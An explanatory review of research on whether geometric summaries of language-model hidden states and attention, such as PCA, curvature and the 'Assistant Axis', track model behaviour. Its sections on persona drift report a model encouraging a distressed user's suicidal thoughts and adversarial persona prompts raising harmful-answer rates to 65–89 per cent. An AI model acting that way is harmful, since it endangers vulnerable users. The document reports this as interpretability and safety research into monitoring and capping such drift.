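# Whether geometric measures of transformer hidden states and attention track model behaviour

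## Hidden states, attention, and what it means for a measure to track behaviour

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it gives a probability to every token that could come next. To do this, it computes many vectors, which anyone with the model's weights can record. Researchers summarise these vectors in a picture or a few numbers, such as how many directions they spread along, how far apart they lie, or how sharply a sequence of them turns. They do the same with the tables of attention weights, which set how much each token draws on the others. Researchers don't yet know whether these geometric summaries track the model's behaviour.

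One reason to use geometric measures is that they can take little extra compute, since the model already produces the vectors when it runs. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026), which compares methods for catching hallucinations (fluent but false answers), reports that recording the vectors takes about 10 milliseconds per prompt, while a method that checks an answer against ten further samples needs ten more runs of the model. However, the slowest method in the comparison is also geometric. It uses the eigenvalues of hidden states from repeated samples, and took about six hours per dataset on a 70-billion-parameter model. Many geometric measures also need no labels, so in principle they work when the right answers aren't available. Some researchers also hope that a model's internal states can reveal what its output doesn't show, such as doubt behind a confident sentence.

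### One sentence through a model

GPT-2 XL is an older open model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. To process the words "The cat sat on the", it looks up a vector of 1,600 numbers for each of the five tokens, assuming each word is one token. It then adds to each a second vector that marks the token's position.

Each layer then changes these vectors in two steps, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail. The first step is attention. GPT-2 XL has 25 independent attention heads per layer. For the token "sat", a head computes a "query" vector from the current vector of "sat" and a "key" vector from each of "The", "cat" and "sat" itself. It multiplies the query with each key to get three scores, then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. Later tokens get no weight. The head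 then takes the weighted average of the three tokens' vectors, multiplies it by the head's own matrix, and adds the result to the vector for "sat". The weights for all five tokens, with one row per token, form that head's attention matrix, a five-by-five table with zeros above the diagonal.

The feed-forward network comes next and treats each token separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix and again adds the result. So the vector for each token is a running sum:

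new state = old state + attention output + feed-forward output

A hidden state is the value of that sum for one token after one layer. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the hidden state of the final "the" into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the model gives "mat" a probability of 1/4 and "floor" 1/8, then in base 2 the surprisal of "mat" is 2 bits and that of "floor" is 3 bits. The entropy of the prediction is the average surprisal over all possible next tokens, weighted by the probabilities the model gives them. It is low when one token takes most of the probability and high when many tokens share it.

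Because each layer only adds to the hidden state, Ferrando and colleagues can write the logit of "mat" as a sum of contributions from every head, every feed-forward network and the original token vector. (Models also rescale their vectors before each step, which complicates the sum a little.) The logit is exactly the dot product of the final hidden state with the unembedding vector for "mat", so it depends on the length of the state and the angle between the two vectors. No such formula links a hidden state at layer 20 to the output, because 28 more layers will change it first, so experiments are needed to find out whether its geometry matters.

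### Clouds, paths and attention matrices

The model computes 240 hidden states for those five tokens, one per token per layer, and 1,200 attention matrices. Nearly every measure starts by grouping them in one of a few ways.

A cloud is a set of hidden states from one layer, usually gathered over many texts. Researchers describe its shape by its principal components (the directions along which it spreads most) or by some count of the dimensions it fills. A path is an ordered series of states. It can run across tokens at a fixed layer, from "The" to "cat" to "sat", or across layers for a fixed token. King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026), in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, use paths across tokens. They subtract each state from the next to get a series of steps, take the angle between consecutive steps, and average three such angles to get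 the recent curvature. An attention matrix records which positions a head drew from. Researchers can study these matrices singly or multiply them across layers, as in attention rollout.

Measures also differ in how many states they compare at once. In *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) sort them into measures on pairs, on triplets (curvature needs three states) and on whole sets. The most common measure on pairs is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions, regardless of their lengths.

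Ignoring the length of hidden-state vectors can greatly change what a measure shows. For the blog post *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, researchers recorded vectors at six points inside every layer of GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and LLaMa-7B. The first token of a text had far longer vectors than any other through the middle layers, and vectors in general grew longer with depth. These differences in length can hide other patterns in a plot of principal components, so the researchers often dropped the first token or scaled all vectors to length one. Two studies of "the hidden states" of one model can therefore disagree because they recorded at different points, or because only one of them dropped the first token or rescaled the vectors.

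### Four kinds of behaviour

The narrowest kind of behaviour is the next-token distribution. The model outputs it at every position, so measuring it requires no judge. King and colleagues compared curvature with the entropy of this distribution in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, expecting a sharply bending path to accompany an uncertain prediction.

A model can be confident and wrong, so predicting whether a single answer is correct is a separate task. Detectors for this task are usually scored by AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen positive case (say, a false answer) above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Many detectors are probes, which are small classifiers or regressions that researchers train on a model's internal activity to predict a label. Unlike a probe, a plain geometric measure usually needs no labelled examples.

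A trait or style can last over a whole conversation. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied how far three chat models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) stay in their trained role as a helpful assistant. They averaged a model's hidden states while it answered as itself, subtracted the average over many characters it played, such as a bard or a ghost, and used the resulting direction as a scale. The measure is a reply's position on this scale, and it should track how much the model still behaves like an assistant.

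The last kind of behaviour is a whole model's performance on held-out text or benchmarks. Each observation is now a trained model rather than a token or an answer, so data are scarce. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 models to study whether geometry tracks performance, which is a lot, but the models had only 4 to 75 million parameters.

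A measure's success in tracking one kind of behaviour is weak evidence that it will track others. For example, curvature could track entropy closely and still not help distinguish true answers from false ones.

### Four strengths of claim

The weakest claim is that a measure and a behaviour correlate. Many studies report the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which measures how well a straight line describes the relation. Spearman correlation ranks both quantities and correlates the ranks. It runs from −1 to 1 and detects any relation that steadily rises or falls, even if it is curved. Haim and McNamee used it on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to test whether pairs of hidden states from different tokens gave more different predictions when the angle between them was wider. The correlation was absent in the early layers and became clearly positive in roughly the last third. Plain distance,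 which depends on both angle and length, showed no stable relation at any depth.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that when two things are correlated, one may cause the other, or something else may cause both. In an invented example of a shared cause, a model answers 200 trivia questions, half of them briefly and half at length. For each answer, a researcher computes the effective rank of the hidden states, which is roughly the number of directions they make real use of. Long answers have more tokens, and therefore more hidden states, which can spread across more directions. The model is also wrong more often when it answers at length. Effective rank and errors can therefore be correlated because both rise with answer length, even if neither affects the other.

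| | Right | Wrong | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 80 | 20 | about 10 |
| Long answers | 40 | 60 | about 30 |

Effective rank averages 25 over the wrong answers and about 17 over the right ones, and it detects errors with an AUROC of 0.71. But suppose that within each row of the table, neither effective rank nor exact length is related to correctness. Then token count also gives an AUROC of 0.71, and effective rank does no better than chance among the short answers alone or the long ones alone. In that case, effective rank predicts errors only because it tracks answer length. Something close to this has happened with real models. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports correlations of 0.76 and 0.80 between effective rank and answer length in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) warns of the same problem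 for paths of hidden states.

A stronger claim is therefore needed, namely that the measure predicts behaviour on new cases and does so better than a simple baseline. King and colleagues tested curvature on tokens held out from the fitting and found a correlation with entropy of about 0.15 at best. The correlation was consistent across two models and two sets of text, and in the middle layers it was stronger than for the alternatives they tried, such as the size of the hidden state. But a correlation of 0.15 means that curvature accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in entropy.

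The right baseline depends on the behaviour. For an answer, it may be the answer's length, the probabilities the model gave to its tokens, or the wording. Hussain and Kantarcioglu built a detector that compares the word content of the false answer and the reference answer, without using the model. It reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, a popular test set whose prompts contain both a correct and a false answer, so a high score there is no evidence that a method detects anything useful inside the model. They then tested methods on two datasets of freely written answers whose wording did not reveal whether they were correct. On one, probes trained with labels reached about 0.91, while every method without labels scored near chance. On the other, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

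Some of those failed methods are geometric. One measures the cosine between hidden states at a middle and a late layer, and another measures the error that remains after projecting states onto their main directions. These failures make it less likely that such methods can work without labels, though only Llama 3.3 70B was tested with all 22. The other eleven models, from 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, were tested with three.

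For whole models, the natural baseline is the loss (average surprisal) on text like the training data. Kulkarni and colleagues computed the effective rank of the unembedding matrix and found that better models tended to have a higher effective rank, but this loss better predicted how a model would perform on unfamiliar text. Batch size and other training settings affected both effective rank and performance, so they may play the same role as length in the invented example.

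Studies of reading use surprisal as the baseline. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) finds that trajectory measures predict how hard people find a word over and above the word's surprisal. However, this is human behaviour. The study also found almost no persistence of direction from one word to the next at the layer that makes the prediction, and concluded that the model itself does not use the trajectory.

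An untrained network is another useful baseline, because a pattern that also appears there did not come from training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-scanning study in which standard analyses found regions "predictive of social emotions" in a dead fish. Probes and several other methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

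Another claim is that the measure changes before the behaviour does, and so could serve as a warning. "Before" may mean earlier in a training run or earlier in a conversation. King and colleagues found that curvature dropped and its link to entropy strengthened at about the same point in the training of Pythia-2.8B, 0.7 per cent of the way through. Kulkarni and colleagues found that effective rank fell sharply just as the loss got worse in a 14-million-parameter Pythia model. Neither measure gave advance warning. Lu and colleagues come closer with a conversation between Llama 3.3 70B and a simulated user in distress. The replies drifted away from the assistant end of the scale over many turns, and the model eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. One conversation cannot show how often similar drift ends harmlessly, which we would need to know to use drift as a warning.

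The strongest of the four claims is that changing the measure changes the behaviour. Joshi and colleagues use refusal as their example. A probe that predicts from a layer whether a model will refuse a request shows only that refusal is decodable there. If editing that layer makes the model refuse, the edit has an effect under the conditions tested, but it may fail on new prompts, and the model may normally refuse through a different mechanism. Joshi and colleagues also note cases where a probe was accurate but pushing the model along the probe's direction did not reliably change its behaviour.

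The measure used by Lu and colleagues passed this kind of test. Pushing hidden states away from the assistant end made the models more likely to take on other identities, and holding them within the normal range reduced harmful replies. Haim and McNamee separated direction from length with a small calendar arithmetic task ("Two months from March is"). In the later layers, turning the last token's hidden state towards that of another answer, while keeping its length, shifted the model's preference to the other month. Changing only the length had no effect at any layer. This is expected at the final layer, because lengthening the state scales all the logits by the same factor and preserves their order.

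Interventions are harder to interpret when the measure is a summary such as curvature, because researchers cannot change curvature directly. They can only move a hidden state, which alters the curvature and much else. King and colleagues nudged single states in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, 300 times per token, and checked whether entropy rose and fell with the curvature. It did when the nudge lay along the path's recent directions, but not when the nudge was in a random direction or along the main directions of the whole cloud, even after the researchers adjusted for how much each type of nudge changed the curvature. If curvature itself drove entropy, equal changes in curvature should have had equal effects however they were produced. More likely, the model is sensitive to movement in certain directions, and curvature partly reflects that movement.

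## Principal component analysis of hidden states

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a common way to plot hidden states, which have too many dimensions to plot directly. In GPT-2 XL, for example, each hidden state consists of 1,600 numbers. PCA finds the directions along which a set of states varies most, so that a researcher can plot each state's position along the top two or three. Because PCA does not use the model's outputs, the plot can show a lot of structure that is unrelated to the model's behaviour. In language models, much of that structure comes from a few very large values.

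### Computing the components

1. Choose a layer and a set of tokens, and record each token's hidden state at that layer.
2. Stack the N states as the rows of a table with d columns, one for each coordinate.
3. Subtract from each column its mean, which centres the cloud on zero. Call the result X.
4. Form the covariance matrix C = XᵀX / N. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries show which coordinates rise and fall together.
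5. Find the eigenvectors of C, which are the directions that C stretches without turning. The eigenvalue of each one is the variance of the states along it. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the first principal component, and the others follow in order, all at right angles to each other.
6. Take the dot product of each centred state with the first few eigenvectors. These are the positions to plot.

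The variance explained by a component is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all eigenvalues.

For example, the states (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1) have a mean of zero. The variance is 100 for the first coordinate and 1 for the second, and the two are uncorrelated, so the covariance matrix C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The first principal component is the first coordinate, which accounts for 100/101, or about 99 per cent, of the variance.

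Now suppose the model answers "yes" when the second coordinate is positive and "no" when it is negative. A plot of the first component shows two groups, at 10 and −10, each containing one "yes" and one "no". The plot keeps 99 per cent of the variance but contains no information about the answer. The next layer can still use the second coordinate by multiplying it by a large weight.

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained probes to recognise a word's grammatical form, such as plural or past tense, from its hidden state. In the middle layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, one principal component accounts for at least 90 per cent of the variance in the hidden states, yet a probe identified the correct form about 96 per cent of the time. That component gives only one number per word, which is unlikely to separate eight grammatical forms, so the probe probably relies on the other components.

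### Choices that change the picture

Some researchers skip centring (step 3). *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* does so to keep the origin in place, but the first component can then point towards the mean. If we add 50 to the second coordinate of all four states in the example, the distances between them stay the same. Without centring, though, that coordinate accounts for 96 per cent of the total and becomes the first component.

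The choice of tokens matters more. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) used only the last token of each text in Llama 3.1 8B and found that later layers needed fewer components than early ones to reach the same share of variance. The last token is useful for studying output because its state produces the next prediction. But it gives only one state per text at each layer, and N states can vary along at most N − 1 directions, so a small number of texts limits the number of components. Using all tokens gives many more states, but it mixes early and late positions and usually includes the first token, whose state often has a very large norm.

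A state's contribution to the variance grows with the square of its length, so a state ten times as long as the others can contribute about a hundred times as much as any other. Scaling every state to length one prevents this but discards any information in the lengths.

Hidden states can be recorded before or after a normalisation layer. In most current models, the input to each attention or feed-forward step is a normalised copy of the hidden state, rescaled to a standard size and then multiplied, coordinate by coordinate, by learned weights. Recording before normalisation captures the running sum itself instead of this input. The normalised copy is often the better choice for a question about behaviour, because a very long state no longer dominates the principal components.

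### Position and layer type in GPT-2 and LLaMA

*Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* applied PCA to hidden states from GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B as the models processed passages from old books. The researchers identify the GPT-2 model as GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, but number its layers 0 to 11. That numbering fits the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters.

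The long state of the first token hardly depends on which token it is. Each entry of LLaMA's vocabulary was tested alone as the first token of a text, and the vast majority produced very long states in the middle layers. GPT-2's position vectors make the first token easy to recognise, but LLaMA encodes only relative position, by rotating queries and keys inside the attention heads. One possible cue for LLaMA is that the first token can attend only to itself.

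The researchers averaged the states over texts and middle layers to isolate the effect of position. In GPT-2, the averages trace a helix, a curve that winds through many dimensions and appears in every pairing of the first six components. The helix comes from the learned position vectors. In LLaMA, early positions form a long tail that leads into a dense cloud, and the pattern fades in the later components. The plots can't show whether this pattern comes from LLaMA's rotary position embeddings or from attention outputs growing more alike as each token averages over more text.

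The researchers also recorded the outputs of the attention and feed-forward steps before the model added them to the running sum. Across the middle layers, the two kinds of output fall in separate regions of the plot. They remain separate when all vectors are scaled to length one, and also under UMAP, a nonlinear method designed to keep neighbouring points together.

The PCA plots of position and of layer type use data averaged over texts. Averaging makes the pattern clearer, but it removes the differences between texts that a measure needs to track the model's predictions. The helix is real structure, but it is the same whether or not the model is about to answer correctly.

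### Massive activations

Massive activations are huge values in a few coordinates of a few tokens' hidden states, usually at the first token and sometimes at punctuation marks. They can be a thousand or more times the typical value. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces them mainly to the feed-forward network of one layer. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that a single coordinate of the input to a feed-forward network controls whether they appear. Later layers only add to the hidden state, so massive activations persist until the last few layers shrink them.

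One such token is enough to dominate the analysis, as Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved for a single text without centring. Let M be the squared length of the first token's state, and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Let α, between 0 and 1, measure how closely the other states line up with the first. Then

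share of the leading direction ≥ (M + αR) / (M + R)

The direction of the first token's state captures all of M and a fraction α of R, so the leading direction must capture at least that much. If a text has 128 tokens, and the first state has length 100 while each of the others has length 1, then M is 10,000 and R is 127. The leading direction then captures at least 98.7 per cent of the total, even if all the other states are orthogonal to it.

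Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also tested this by deleting what the first layer's feed-forward network adds to the first token in LLaMA3 8B. The first token's state then stayed within about twice the length of the others, and the states no longer collapsed onto one direction. Attention heads also stopped concentrating on the first token. This supports the view that massive activations help create attention sinks, which are tokens a head can attend to with little effect when its output isn't needed.

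Models may not need massive activations to rescale their hidden states. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) reports that models train with much smaller activations when the architecture gives them another way to rescale. But *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports that when researchers split the residual stream in two, massive activations still formed at the first token in models of 160 and 290 million parameters.

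The effect on PCA is large across model families. In ten models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the first component held between 70 and 99.9 per cent of the variance in the middle layer. The effect of dropping the first token varied widely between models.

| Model | First component's share, all tokens | Without the first token |
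|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 97% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

In GPT-2 and Llama, the dominant component does little more than separate the first token from the rest. In Pythia and Qwen, it must also reflect other tokens. The component's share of the variance also depends on depth. In a separate run on Pythia-1.4B, it was 93 to 94 per cent at layers 3 and 12 but 11 per cent at the final layer.

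Li and Subramani counted how many principal components it takes to explain a given share of the variance in a model's middle layer. Their results seem at first to conflict with those above.

| Model | 50% of variance | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8 | 130 | 794 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 240 | 727 | 2,051 |

In Li and Subramani's count, Llama 3.1 8B needs 240 components to reach half the variance, while Delisle and Tan found 97 per cent of the variance on a single component of the same model at about the same depth. The results probably differ because the two studies recorded different tokens. Llama models place a special start token before every text, and the massive activations are concentrated there. Delisle and Tan kept that token, whereas Li and Subramani recorded only words. GPT-2 has no start token, so the first word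 of the text takes that position, and in Li and Subramani's count GPT-2 also collapses to one component. The largest values they recorded are consistent with this explanation, at about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama. A reported difference between models in whether they "compress" their middle layers may therefore depend on whether the sample included a single token.

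Massive activations can also make a poor reconstruction of the hidden states look nearly perfect. Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders, which rebuild each hidden state from a few directions in a large learned set. On Qwen2.5-7B, the autoencoders explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance. They rebuilt the first component almost exactly but missed 33 per cent of the variance in the other components.

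### Outlier dimensions

Massive activations occur at particular tokens, while an outlier dimension is a coordinate with extreme values across most tokens, whatever the text. The two overlap, since the largest values often occur in an outlier dimension at the first token, but they seem to have different causes.

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, trained GPT-2 models of about 130 million parameters and found that heavy attention to the first token and outlier dimensions in the hidden states have separate causes. An attention head's weights must normally add up to one, so the head has to attend to something. The researchers added 1 to the denominator of the softmax so that the weights could add up to less. The share of cases in which the first token drew the most attention fell from 53 to 2 per cent, but the outlier dimensions remained. These disappeared when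 the models were trained with plain gradient descent, and the researchers concluded that their main cause is Adam, the usual training algorithm, which adjusts the step size for each parameter separately. A version of Adam that works in rotated coordinates also removed them without making the models worse.

A model without outlier dimensions can still have a dominant principal component, because rotating all the hidden states together doesn't change the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix. If a direction of very high variance is spread evenly over thousands of coordinates, none of them is an outlier, but PCA will still rank the direction first.

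Definitions of outlier dimensions also differ, which affects how they show up in PCA. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff, 2023) defines an outlier as a dimension whose variance is at least five times the average. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) instead requires the dimension's median value to be among the most extreme 1 per cent of all values in the layer. A dimension with the same extreme value for every token, such as 50, is an outlier by the second definition, but it has no variance, so PCA removes it when subtracting the mean.

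Macocco and colleagues found that many models depend on their outlier dimensions, so deleting them as noise can make predictions worse. They studied the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and set the outlier dimensions to zero while each model predicted the next word in 50,000 passages. In Pythia-12B, zeroing 36 of 5,120 dimensions cut accuracy from 43.0 to 34.3 per cent. In Qwen 14B, zeroing 38 cut it from 49.9 to 32.2 per cent. Zeroing the same number of random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 per cent.

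In five of the eight models, the outlier dimensions raise the logits of common words. With only these dimensions kept, Pythia-12B predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages. They favour "the" just as strongly in passages where the full model predicts "States", but there the other dimensions outweigh them. The outliers therefore act much like a constant added to the logits of frequent words, and PCA removes the constant part when it subtracts the mean.

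The other three models differ. OPT-13B and Gemma 9B lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy without their outliers. StableLM 12B lost 19 points, but its outliers did not favour common words, and their function is unclear.

Pythia-12B already predicted common words too often at step 500 of training, when it had only one outlier dimension. Outlier dimensions became numerous around steps 3,000 to 4,000, and removing them clearly hurt accuracy only after that. Training seems to have moved an existing tendency into a few dedicated dimensions, so their appearance would not have given early warning of it.

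Outlier dimensions can also carry information about a task. Rudman and colleagues fine-tuned eight small models, including GPT-2 and Pythia models of 70 to 410 million parameters, on five tasks with two possible answers, such as judging whether a review is positive. They then classified the examples in each task by applying a single threshold to the dimension with the highest variance. In GPT-2, this was 79.7 per cent accurate on average, compared with 81.9 per cent for the full model. In BERT, it was only 69.4 per cent accurate, compared with 83.6 per cent. On one task, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, a threshold on BERT's highest-variance dimension lost over a fifth of the full model's accuracy, while a threshold on the fifth-highest lost less than 1 per cent.

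These models had just been trained on the same tasks, so the result may not hold for a general-purpose model. As with any probe, only separate tests can show whether these high-variance directions drive the output.

### Checks before interpreting a plot

The simplest check is to drop the first token, including any start token, and run PCA again. If the leading component disappears, as it does in GPT-2 and Llama, it mostly marked position. If it survives, as it does in Qwen, analysts can filter hidden states by vector length instead. Delisle and Tan did this when they tested published sparse autoencoders for Qwen models. Excluding states more than 5, 10 or 20 times the median length removed about 0.8 per cent of the data. Before filtering, the share of variance that the autoencoders missed was 92 to 220 times as large outside the first component as overall. After filtering, the two shares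 were almost equal.

Another check is to clip the outlier dimensions. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) clips the five dimensions of highest variance to within three standard deviations of their mean, then recomputes its measures of dimensionality. In its sample, the largest dimension held about 9 per cent of the variance on average and the top five about 19 per cent, so outliers do not dominate every dataset. A result that changes a lot after clipping depends on a few coordinates. The model may still use those coordinates, as the last-layer ablations show, so it makes sense to report results with and without clipping.

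An analyst can also compare the model with an untrained copy, but massive activations develop during training. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that in Pythia-410M and Pythia-6.9B they appear around step 1,000 of 143,000, at about the same time as the hidden states collapse onto one direction. A trained model can therefore look very different from an untrained one merely because its first token's hidden state has become very large. The comparison is more informative if the analyst excludes the first token and any other extreme states from both models.

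## Principal components of states averaged over different behaviours

A behaviour appears in the leading components of ordinary PCA only if it accounts for a large share of the variance. Researchers who already have a behaviour in mind often average the hidden states over many responses that show one role or trait, repeat this for other roles or traits, and run PCA on the averages. With only two groups of responses, they can instead subtract one average from the other to get a difference-of-means direction.

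### Why averaging helps

A hidden state depends on the topic, the syntax and the current word as well as on the behaviour. Suppose topic and syntax contribute a variance of 100, and the role the model is playing contributes a variance of 1. In a PCA of single states, role accounts for about 1 per cent of the variance. If a researcher averages 1,200 independent states for each role, the variance from topic and syntax falls to 100/1,200, or about 0.08, while that from role stays at 1. Role then accounts for about 92 per cent of the variance among the averages. Asking every role the same questions helps further, because PCA subtracts the mean, which removes any effect the questions have equally on all the averages.

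Averaging keeps anything that regularly accompanies a role. If a model writes shorter lines when it plays a poet, the "poet" average reflects short lines as well as the persona. The variance explained is also measured across the averages, so a component that explains most of it may explain little of the variance among ordinary hidden states.

### Role vectors and the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues used this method to find the Assistant Axis, the scale from other characters to a chat model's trained role as a helpful assistant. They built their role vectors as follows:

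1. With the help of a language model, they listed 275 roles and wrote five system prompts (standing instructions to the model) for each.
2. They asked the same 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 responses per role.
3. A second language model judged whether each response played the role fully, partly (while still identifying as an AI) or not at all.
4. They averaged the middle-layer hidden states over the response tokens, separately for full and partial role-play, and kept each average that had at least ten responses behind it.
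5. They subtracted the mean of these role vectors and ran PCA.

| Model | Role vectors | Components for 70% of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 |

The 448 vectors in this persona space can vary along at most 447 directions, and averaging had already removed most variation unrelated to persona. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper, calls the space "remarkably low-dimensional" because a hidden state has thousands of coordinates. In 18,777 responses from ordinary chats, Lu and colleagues found that the components of persona space explained only 19.4 to 33.6 per cent of the variance, depending on the model. They think the rest mostly reflects the responses' content and syntax.

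The first component runs from characters such as bard and ghost to roles such as reviewer and consultant. It orders the roles in nearly the same way in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The second component is similar in Qwen and Llama (0.89) but not in Gemma (below 0.61). The researchers then located each model's default assistant on the components by averaging its hidden states when it answered as itself. On the first component, the default assistant was 3 per cent of the range from one end. On the next nine, it was closer to the middle, at 27 to 50 per cent of the range from the nearer end.

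How the responses were sorted may have helped produce this result. At least 102 roles in Llama and at least 188 in Qwen had two vectors, one from responses that dropped the AI identity and one from responses that kept it. The data therefore already contained a contrast between assistant and character, which PCA could pick up.

For their experiments, Lu and colleagues replaced the first component with the difference of means between the default assistant and the fully played roles. At the middle layer, the cosine between this direction and the first component was above 0.71 in every model. This is far higher than chance would give in thousands of dimensions, but it allows an angle of up to 45 degrees. They recommend the difference of means for other models because the first component may be something else there.

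The researchers also looked for the axis in the base version of Gemma, which has not had chat training. Its first three principal components had cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the chat model. But the base model was reading responses written by the chat model, so part of the match may come from the shared text. Steering, or adding a direction to the hidden states as the model runs, gives better evidence. Steering the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B towards the assistant end made them complete "My job is to" more often with supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant, and less often with a spiritual purpose.

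### Position on the axis and the persona in conversation

Lu and colleagues tested how a model's position changes during a conversation by having other language models play the user. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The three chat models stayed near the assistant end when the subject was coding or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in discussions about the nature of AI.

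The researchers turned each user message into an embedding, a vector that summarises its meaning, and used it to predict where the model's next reply would fall on the axis. The embeddings explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in position, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the reply moved from the previous one. A monitor that reads only the user's messages is therefore a strong baseline for any warning system based on the axis.

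Another experiment tested whether position predicts later harm. The model first answered a harmless question while playing one of the 275 roles, then received a harmful request in the second turn. The further the first reply lay from the assistant end, the more often the model complied with the harmful request, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Position accounts for 15 to 27 per cent of the variation in compliance. It was measured before the harmful reply, but the role prompt preceded both and could have caused both. The kind of role also matters. "Angel" and "demon" lie about equally far from the assistant, but models playing a demon gave more harmful answers.

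### Steering and capping

Lu and colleagues tested steering on 50 roles, such as lawyer, that the models normally play while still calling themselves an AI. As they steered away from the assistant end, Qwen often stopped calling itself an AI and invented a human life with a birthplace and years of experience, while Gemma tended to adopt non-human characters. Under stronger steering, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, theatrical prose.

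The researchers also used adversarial prompts that ask a model to adopt a persona willing to help with harmful requests. These prompts raised the rate of harmful answers from 0.5–4.5 per cent to 65–89 per cent. Steering towards the assistant end lowered the rate significantly, usually because the model gave a harmless answer rather than refusing.

Constant steering changes every hidden state, even when the model is behaving normally. Activation capping changes only those that fall below a threshold τ on the axis:

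new h = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the hidden state and v is the axis, scaled to length one. If τ is 5 and a state's position h·v is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and raises the position to 5. If the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and the state doesn't change. Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of positions in their role-play data, which was close to the average for normal assistant responses. They capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

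Capping cut harmful responses to the adversarial prompts by nearly 60 per cent without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks, which covered instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Some settings raised scores slightly. But the researchers chose the layers and threshold by trying many combinations on these same tests, so the trade-off may be somewhat worse on new ones. When they replayed the conversation in which Llama had encouraged suicidal thoughts, this time with capping, the model's reply acknowledged the user's distress and suggested contact with other people.

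### Separating a real effect from a shared direction

Many directions change a model's output if its hidden states are pushed far enough along them. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, tried 50 random directions at each of three layers of Gemma 3 4B. Of the 150, 86 changed the text in a consistent way, for example by making it more melancholic. None brought out the assistant's identity or typical traits, which suggests that bringing these out requires specific directions.

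Movement along an axis is also hard to interpret when a researcher has added a vector w to the hidden state. The addition moves the state along the axis in proportion to the cosine between w and the axis, even if the change has no effect on the model's output. Later layers transform the added vector, so the cosine alone isn't enough to predict the movement in those layers.

Danilov and colleagues used a cosine-matched control to estimate how steering affects hidden states. They built their own axis from the difference between the mean hidden states for replies to 40 neutral prompts with and without an assigned persona. They then steered with features, the directions a sparse autoencoder learns, and measured how far each one moved the hidden states along the axis. They repeated this with 40 randomly chosen features. At every later layer, they fitted a straight line to the random features to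 predict movement from cosine similarity with the axis, and counted only the movement beyond this line as a real effect.

For example, suppose random features with a cosine of 0.1 typically move the states by 2 units, and a feature of interest with the same cosine moves them by 5. The real effect is then 3 units. If the random features scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 1.5, the feature's score is 3/1.5 = 2.

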